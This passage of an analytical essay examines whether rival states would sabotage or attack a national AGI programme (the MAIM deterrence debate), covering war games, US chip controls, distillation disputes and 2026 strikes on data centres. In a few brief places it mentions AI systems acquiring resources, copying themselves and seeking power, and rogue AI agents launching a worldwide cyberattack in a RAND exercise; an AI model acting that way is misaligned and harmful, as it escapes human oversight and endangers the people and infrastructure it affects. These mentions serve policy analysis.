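Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the case for an American crash programme, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, China and Russia would see an American programme as a threat to their survival and might risk war to stop it. A rival would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the programme, or expected to win the race itself. The case for racing already assumes that governments understand the stakes, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size.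 A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, in which case the United States might lose.

They aim to show people who already accept their assumptions that racing is dangerous. They do not claim that the assumptions are true, so their argument is not a forecast. Their list of reasons a rival might hold back also omits an important one, which is that the rival might see the danger clearly but have no good way to stop the programme.

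Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests MAIM more systematically in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He had earlier co-written a critique of MAIM with Peter Wildeford. The paper separates the prediction that rivals will block a bid for superintelligence from the recommendation that governments should welcome this and make it more stable. A person could accept the prediction and still think the result would be a disaster.

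### Noticing the programme and taking it seriously

China would probably know about a large American programme. Delaney expects it to watch American AI closely and doubts that American security is good enough to keep Chinese spies out. He also expects AI to improve quickly, but over months or years rather than days, which would give China time to react. Much faster progress might take China by surprise, while the United States might never gain a decisive lead if progress were much slower.

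It is less certain that Chinese leaders would draw the conclusion on which MAIM depends. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could spend its effort on other designs and realise its mistake too late. Even excellent spies can only report what a programme is doing, and nobody can reliably predict how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues expect governments in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which would make preventive war less likely.

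The Soviet case supports them, since Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to start a crash programme. A challenger that waits for equally strong evidence of AGI might be too late to stop it.

### What the leader would do with its power

Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists what enthusiasts think AGI could provide:

- military and cyber weapons that other states cannot defend against
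- protection from a large nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- ways to manipulate a rival's political system

A rival might tolerate an enormously rich neighbour, but it would be much more frightened of an enemy that was safe from nuclear attack and could interfere in its politics.

Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who said openly in 2024 that he hoped democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and so bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so this hope is unlikely to reassure leaders in Beijing and Moscow.

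The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but a commitment problem would make that promise worthless. Delaney mentions that the United States might get around this by building into its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and having the AI block any attempt to create a successor without the rule. He doubts that Washington would agree to such a tight constraint. China would also need a way to check that the rule existed and worked.

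A state with a decisive advantage might still leave its rivals alone. The United States could be certain of winning a confrontation with China and still suffer heavy losses, especially if a few Chinese warheads survived, and it might gain more from trade. But China could eventually catch up, and Delaney points out that the United States might want to prevent this by weakening China while it still could. Chinese leaders would have to guess what a future US president would decide.

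State control would make this fear worse. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private laboratory had built. Chinese leaders would have much less reason for doubt if the government ran the programme. They would also find it easier to justify an attack, at least to themselves. Delaney observes that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside what states now regard as acceptable, but a programme under the defence department would look more like an ordinary military target. But the American government could hardly treat an attack on its own programme as a commercial dispute, so the attacker would have to expect a stronger response.

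### Copying the leader instead

China might prefer the United States to build AGI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steals or copies the results, and relies on its own ability to apply the technology. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would damage the research China hoped to exploit. Delaney also gives this as a reason to doubt MAIM, although he adds that China's shortage of chips might still leave it behind.

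Russia cannot compete seriously in AI, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack. But Russia also has less to fear from losing the race, because its much larger nuclear arsenal would be harder for an AGI to disarm.

### Whether an attack would stop the programme

Delaney counts an attack on American AI as effective if it causes a delay of at least six months, a modest target that he thinks a determined China could probably reach. Much of the computing power for frontier AI is in a few places, which he considers fairly easy to damage. The United States could respond by moving its work to protected sites or spreading it across many locations, but this would take money and time, and the delay might be all that China wanted. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough, and that eliminating a rival's programme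 may not be feasible.

The value of a delay depends on how far behind the challenger is. If it trails by a year and the two programmes progress at the same speed, a six-month delay halves the gap. But if it trails by five years, the same delay achieves almost nothing unless the challenger can repeat the attack. The 2025 bombing of Iran, a much weaker country, delayed a possible nuclear weapon by perhaps three to nine months.

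Covert action requires few resources, and Mueller points out that a state has little reason not to try such an attack even if the chance of success is tiny. The victim may also be unable to prove who attacked it, and so cannot reliably deter the attacker by threatening to retaliate. Low-level sabotage is therefore much more likely than an air strike, but it is also much less likely to stop a well-protected programme, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran showed.

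### Is MAIM like mutual assured destruction?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Much of the early criticism concerned this comparison. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney argued in a critique that mutual sabotage probably would not work. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to identify the changes MAIM would need before it could deter anyone.

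Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be impossible to miss, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first against a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered that the comparison with MAD was loose and that their argument did not depend on it.

That answer does not settle when a rival should act. Analysts usually suggest the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development, but this happens gradually. Delaney warns that the leader could add computing power in small steps, none of which seems worth starting a war over.

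Supporters of MAIM have two good replies. Vague threats can still deter, as when Russia limits its incursions into NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. The challenger can also start with minor sabotage and do more damage if the leader continues, showing the leader where the challenger's limits are and leaving time to negotiate. Delaney finds this fairly persuasive, but Iran is a discouraging example. Its enemies moved from sabotage and assassination to bombing over about fifteen years. Iran kept enriching uranium until it was bombed, and the United States would be much harder to intimidate.

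MAIM also works only if both programmes remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might oppose the best security for American laboratories, so that China could see what was happening and intervene without bombs. A government that had just spent billions on a national AGI programme would probably not accept this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a critic of MAIM, rejects a peace based on threats of preventive war and proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead.

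### Risking war with a nuclear power

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack. Both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so the attacker could hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. If the attack could destroy enough to remove the American lead, the rival might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. They add that having cyber and conventional weapons could make a rival more likely to attack, because using them would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

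A country under attack might not be able to tell that the attack was limited. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have a way to assure Americans that any long-range missiles it launched at them carried conventional warheads. American officers might have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack had begun. This gives China a strong reason to choose a more discreet form of attack than missiles.

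Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

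The Cuban crisis shows that leaders will sometimes accept a terrible risk, but it differs from an AGI race in several ways. The United States was the stronger side in 1962. It had photographs of the missiles, and everyone understood what nuclear missiles could do. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. A challenger facing an AGI programme would have weaker evidence and could not blockade a data centre. It might instead use sanctions, export controls or a proxy war, all of which Delaney mentions as alternatives to attacking AI directly.

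The leader would then have to choose between slowing down and fighting on. Delaney thinks most Americans would care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could present a slowdown as a decision about safety. Hawks might still win the argument by calling it surrender. China has also issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might assume it was bluffing. Much would depend on whether China would restrain its own programme, because the United States would have little reason to give way if China attacked American AI while racing ahead itself.

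### One analyst's odds

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will work as predicted, based on multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and cause a delay of at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

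The same figures imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects this but causes no serious delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

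The figures therefore imply a 42% chance of an effective attack, which is much higher than the headline number suggests. In two out of five of those cases, the United States refuses to back down, which is when a major war is most likely. The estimated chance that MAIM works is also very sensitive to small changes in Delaney's three figures. If all three were 15 percentage points lower, it would be about 11%, and if they were all 15 points higher, it would be about 48%.

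Delaney acknowledges that these are his own judgements and that the claims affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. His 42% covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and he thinks the milder actions are far more likely, so it is not an estimate of the chance of war.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, approach the question from the study of war rather than from AI. They identify four variables that should affect a government's decision:

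- what kind of shift in power it expects
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what they would cost
- whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes extreme demands without fighting

After applying these to three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

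Most discussion of MAIM concerns China attacking because it is behind, but Burdette and Demelash's variables suggest several reasons why the leader might be the greater danger.

| Variable | Challenger attacks to prevent a monopoly | Monopoly holder attacks to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Speculative, because nobody has AGI yet | Clearer, because the holder can see what its AGI does |
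| Effectiveness | Must stop a larger and more advanced programme | Can use its AGI against a weaker programme |
| Cost | Retaliation by the leading state | Nuclear retaliation, if the rival can still carry it out |
| Expected conflict | Fear of domination | Fear of losing a dominant position |

The challenger has more to lose than the leading state, because being dominated is worse than having to share power. That is probably its strongest reason to attack, and it could outweigh the others if its leaders were convinced they faced destruction. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might "roll the iron dice" in such a case. The leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was irreversible, that their enemies were committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war. Few governments are likely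 to believe all three.

The risk also depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a government that is behind can hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that advisers who warn leaders about the power of AGI could make war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant is also risky, since they might blunder into a race without seeing how it looked to the other side.

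The nuclear record partly supports Burdette and Demelash. Israel has attacked three countries to protect its regional monopoly, whereas no challenger is known to have started a war by bombing a rival's nuclear programme. But Israel's targets had no nuclear weapons. The American monopoly in the 1940s and American superiority over China in the 1960s are closer to the present situation, because both rivals were huge countries that could fight a long war. The United States attacked neither the Soviet Union nor China. The record therefore gives more support to the finding that war is unlikely than to the ranking of the two kinds of attack.

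Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics also make an American attack on China look more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. They found that a country is more likely to attack another's nuclear programme if the two have a history of violence, if their interests differ widely, and if the target is an autocracy. The first two conditions apply in both directions, but only China is an autocracy. This is weak evidence, since their data left out targets that already had nuclear weapons.

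Some American writers are already thinking about such an attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank report on rivalry with China, suggests that if a surprise breakthrough put China close to reaching AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres involved before China succeeds. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in *TIME*, presents MAIM as an American policy, under which the United States would threaten to retaliate against any rival project aimed at superintelligence. MAIM is supposed to restrain every country equally, but such a threat can easily become a way for the leading country to keep its lead.

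### Attacks in a war that has already begun

In all three nuclear cases where a challenger attacked, it was already at war with its target. The same could happen with AI. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Mueller argues that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, whatever it thought about AGI. Delaney agrees that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had started.

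In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a much weaker state will hit an American company's data centres if it is already fighting the United States, but they are not evidence that Iran wanted to stop an AGI programme. The data centres were also in neighbouring countries, which were far easier for Iran to reach than the American mainland.

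### What players have done in exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's state-led AGI programme, so some researchers have asked people to act out the decision. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and AI companies, mainly in the United States and China, as AI becomes more powerful. Facilitators decide the outcomes of the teams' moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

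Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that races were destabilising and that cybersecurity was very important. Teams often negotiated international agreements, but these did not always hold, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings are general patterns that the facilitators noticed, so they are better evidence of the problems players run into than of how often a trailing team attacks. The importance of cybersecurity fits the view that theft and covert interference are more tempting than open war.

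RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are more like a government meeting than a contest between teams. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players recommended ways for the US government to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Players who believed that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

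The exercise supports Mueller's claim that beliefs about the technology matter more than the technology itself, because players who used different definitions reached different conclusions. It is weak evidence of what China would do, since the players were advising Washington.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes another exercise in the series, which concerned a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents rather than a rival's bid for AGI. Players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security, and one of their main problems was establishing who was responsible for the attack. A government in a real AGI race could have the same difficulty. It might blame a rival for damage that an AI had done by itself, or mistake a rival's sabotage for an AI malfunction.

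### How the script shapes the result

A simple calculation shows how much the organisers of a game can determine without meaning to. Suppose the trailing side thinks there is a probability q that the leader will gain dominance, and that an attack would prevent this with probability s. An attack also brings a probability r of general war, which the trailing side considers exactly as bad as being dominated. It should then attack if

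q × s > r.

If the script describes the leader as almost certain to succeed and an attack as probably effective, q might be 0.9 and s might be 0.8. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of general war is below 72%. If the script instead describes experts as divided about AGI and gives the leader backup sites, both numbers might be 0.3, and the trailing side should attack only if the chance of war is below 9%. When the chance of war is between 9% and 72%, a few sentences in the briefing therefore determine whether equally sensible players attack.

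The same applies to written arguments. Katzke and Futerman assume a high q because they take for granted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that rivals know it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to doubt this, and also doubt that an attack would work, so both their numbers are lower. Much of the disagreement about whether a rival would attack comes from disagreement about these inputs.

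Games have other weaknesses as predictions. Nobody dies if a player starts a nuclear war, and a game that stops when someone builds AGI gives the losing side little reason to preserve anything for afterwards. American or European players playing Chinese leaders may also act on their own idea of how China behaves. These problems could push the results either way. Players might be reckless because the war is imaginary, or too cautious because they do not feel the fear a real government would.

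Exercises also compress time. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs took about five months just to plan a conventional attack on China's nuclear plants. Players who must advise the president within an afternoon cannot consult allies, discover that the intelligence is wrong or wait for tempers to cool. If AI progress became fast enough, real leaders might not have time for these things either.

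## How governments have responded to rivals' AI programmes so far

Governments have been responding to rivals' AI programmes for several years, mostly without force. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China is building its own chips, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. During the war with Iran, several data centres and a university's AI centre were attacked, but there is little evidence that either side was mainly trying to stop the other from developing AI.

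### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began blocking sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The aim resembles that of Groves, who tried to deny rivals uranium, but Washington has pursued it much less consistently than he did.

| Date | American measure | Chinese access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | Tighter |
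| November 2023 | Licences required for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Trump administration declines to enforce that rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that foreign subsidiaries still need licences | Tighter |
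| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres that rent out chips to Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

Until January 2026 American officials normally refused licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now judge each application separately, provided that there are enough chips for American buyers and an independent American laboratory tests the shipment. Trump had announced a month earlier that the government would take a quarter of the revenue. Selling the chips for a share of the revenue suggests that the government did not expect them to decide who dominated the world. Officials could still have thought AI was vital, because supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

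Chinese companies also looked for chips outside China. Quartz (2026) reported on whether some had bought Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left the law unclear. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, replied that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

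A company that cannot buy chips can still rent them over the internet. The bureau addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

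Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

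Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centres. Operators already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The bureau fears that chips sold in these countries will end up in China.

The same rule abolished Biden's export control on the weights of certain advanced models, which Trump had not enforced. The US government now puts more legal effort into controlling chips than weights.

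### How much the controls have slowed China

The remote-access rule is too new to have had a measurable effect, and the effect of the earlier controls is hard to separate from that of other events. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. This gap might mean that the controls have failed, or that China would have caught up without them.

Chinese developers seem short of chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in how people see the controls, but if the forecast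 is right, the delay would be a serious handicap in a fast-moving field.

The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they would have struggled to win from Nvidia. Similarly, Groves's attempt to corner the uranium supply gave the Soviet Union a reason to search harder for its own uranium.

### China's own denial

China can also use denial, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms through the Affiliates Rule.

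Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and both governments backed down. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, while China suspended its new controls and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, some of which it had restricted since 2023. The American suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

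China's control of rare earths gives it a way to retaliate against American pressure that is much safer than sabotage or war and has already worked once. Stalin had no comparable option when Groves tried to keep uranium from him.

### Chips and models made in China

China's counter-programme is clearest in chips. In 2024 the state set up the third phase of its main semiconductor fund with about $47 billion. Officials have also steered companies away from American products. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any. The regulator may have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, but a government that expected sabotage would also have good reason to suspect chips designed by its rival.

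It is less clear what China wants the chips for. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that AI needed the "new whole-nation system", meaning the concentration of the country's resources on a strategic goal. Chinese leaders trace this approach to the programme that built the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. In the same speech Xi called for an emphasis on applications. The "AI Plus" plan that followed in August aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. An economy could meet those targets without AGI.

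In April 2023 China's Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the next month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots. Translating it as "AGI" makes Chinese policy look much more like a race to superintelligence.

Stalin's decree of August 1945 gave one committee control of all Soviet atomic work. China, by contrast, has several competing AI companies, which choose their own designs and often publish their results. It is building the industrial base a state-led AGI programme would need, but has not publicly put anyone in charge of such a programme. The United States is in a similar position, despite its Genesis Mission.

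### Distillation and theft

Chinese companies can learn from American models without stealing them. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale".

China called American accusations of AI theft "groundless", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In talks that July, its officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere use it, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

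The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helps. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in the official's explanation, because it implies that China could not have made the progress on its own and that a crackdown would work.

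Unlike Fuchs's spying, distillation depends on the leader selling access to its model. If a state-led programme kept its best model secret, rivals could not distil it and would have to rely on hacking and spies, which are much riskier ways to learn the same things.

US prosecutors have proved at least one serious theft of AI trade secrets in court. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While secretly working with companies in China, Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers. The jury found that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, but its verdict does not establish that the government sent him. No public case has shown a state stealing the weights of a leading American model.

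### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks.

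Iran gave several reasons for its attacks, and none of them was to slow American AI.

| Attack on Amazon | Iran's stated reason |
|---|---|
| March 2026, Emirates and Bahrain | To find out how the sites supported enemy forces |
| April 2026, Bahrain | Retaliation for assassinations |
| July 2026, Bahrain | American strikes on a nuclear power plant, and Amazon's work for US military intelligence |

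Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) gives the March explanation and reports that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports the April claim about assassinations. For July, w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the Revolutionary Guards on the power plant under construction at Darkhovin, while CNN cites the intelligence work.

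The claims need some caution. In April the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the emirate's government denied it (China Daily, 2026). RUSI's researchers doubt that Iran knew in March whether the buildings held any military data. They think Iran wanted to raise the cost of the war, disrupt daily life and perhaps interfere with military computing. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

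One of these aims does involve AI. The Gulf states have spent heavily to become the third centre of AI after the United States and China, and RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare off the investors they need. Losing those investors would hurt the region's AI business, but Iran's purpose would be to punish allies of the United States. Iran has bombed the same countries' refineries and tourist attractions for much the same reason.

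The attacks did show how vulnerable data centres are. An insurance executive told CNN that they are giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to protect them from bombs. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon admitted it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Cheap drones had caused damage that lasted at least six months, and Delaney counts an attack on an AI programme as effective if it causes a delay of that length. But Amazon told its customers to move their work elsewhere, and most of its capacity was far from the war.

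### The strike on Sharif University

The nearest thing to an attack on a rival's AI programme was an air strike on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on 6 April 2026, which damaged buildings that housed an AI centre. *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026) reports that the centre's staff had spent two years training models in Persian, and that a student who worked there said most of the equipment was gone. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) adds that the university's data centre supported Iran's national AI platform.

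The university's president believed the attackers wanted to keep Iran from acquiring AI, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*. He could be right, but he was in no position to know. Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility for the strike, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). Israel justified bombing universities in general by saying that Iran's armed forces used them. A student newsletter at another Tehran university claimed that the damaged parts of Sharif had been used for drone research, while the student from the AI centre insisted that it had no military connection.

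The other targets are evidence against the president's explanation. Iran's science ministry reported that at least 30 universities had come under fire, and the strikes also hit a vaccine laboratory and a plasma and laser laboratory. The attackers bombed so many scientific sites that they did not need a special reason to include an AI centre. Iraq's raids on the Bushehr nuclear power station in the 1980s are a good comparison because they were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

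Even if AI was the target, the bombing of Sharif would be weak evidence of how a challenger would respond to a state-led AGI programme. Whoever bombed it was already at war with Iran and far ahead of it in AI, and nobody thought that a centre training Persian-language models under sanctions was close to AGI.

### What Chinese officials say about dominance

In July 2026 the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, took up an American writer's suggestion that the United States treats AI like nuclear weapons and China treats it like nuclear energy. Its editorial, *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), argues that monopolies "may preserve a short-term advantage" but that only openness keeps innovation going. It also argues that AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology did because others can copy and retrain a model at relatively low cost. If China's leaders believe this, they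 do not expect anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage and have little reason to attack an American programme.

The editorial's argument that monopolies fail may not be sincere, since a country that is behind and cannot buy the best chips has good reason to make it. Stalin and Mao both belittled the atomic bomb in public and built it anyway. China's practice of releasing models openly is consistent with the editorial, but it could also help a challenger win users from a richer competitor.

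The security minister, Chen Yixin, sounded more worried in September 2026. The Straits Times reports that Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen feared hacking with existing tools, and the proposed remedy was better security. MAIM depends on a much greater fear, that of permanent domination, though a government could move from one to the other as models improved.

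### Loss of control and diplomacy

Chinese regulators take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, at least on paper. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the internet regulator's guidance listed the risk that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then described the danger as a threat to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and in July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

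This gives China a motive to restrain its own work and to stop an American programme that looked unsafe, although no official is known to have threatened to stop one.

Beijing becomes more suspicious when Americans propose slowing down. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and an attempt to hold China back. Soviet officials reacted similarly in 1946 to the American plan for international control of atomic energy. American chip controls make China's suspicion reasonable, since the United States is asking for restraint while also trying to keep China behind.

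Trump's position has the same difficulty from the American side. He told reporters in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Each government will consider limits that do not put it behind the other, and neither has a good way to check what the other is doing. The most concrete agreement between the two countries is still a narrow one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

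Britain is trying to widen the talks. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027. China and the United States are G20 members, but neither has to sign.

### Do leaders expect a decisive advantage?

Governments' choices are probably better evidence of what they expect than their speeches. The United States has let companies sell China some advanced chips in return for a share of the revenue, and has traded another restriction for rare earths. China has set targets for spreading AI through its economy and lets its companies give models away. The two governments seem to be competing over an extremely valuable industry with military uses. Neither has behaved as if it expects the first country to build AGI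 to rule the others within a few years.

American policy may be moving towards the more alarming view. Within three months of the distillation accusation in September 2026, the US government restricted remote access to chips and set up a task force with "Super Intelligence" in its name. But the restrictions still allow licences, and the name is mostly branding.

Governments may have shown this restraint partly because there is nothing yet to attack. No state is known to be close to a lasting monopoly on AGI, so no rival has yet faced the choice that Katzke and Futerman or Delaney describe. Peaceful behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed a rival was a year away from such a monopoly.

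Covert action would also be missing from the public record. The public did not learn until the 1990s that Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Stuxnet had been operating in Iran for at least a year before a security company found it in 2010. Sabotage of an AI programme might be even harder to recognise, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a company that suspected an attack might keep quiet to protect its share price.

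The Soviet case shows that a slow start is weak evidence of what a rival will do later. Even someone who had read every Soviet file in July 1945 would have found no sign of the crash programme that began the next month.

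## Sharing or restraining a monopoly: the Baruch Plan and proposals for AGI

A state that is ahead could try to avoid both a race and an attack by sharing its advantage, limiting it or giving it up. The United States offered to do this in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. Researchers have since suggested other ways a country leading in AI could make its rivals less afraid.

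### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

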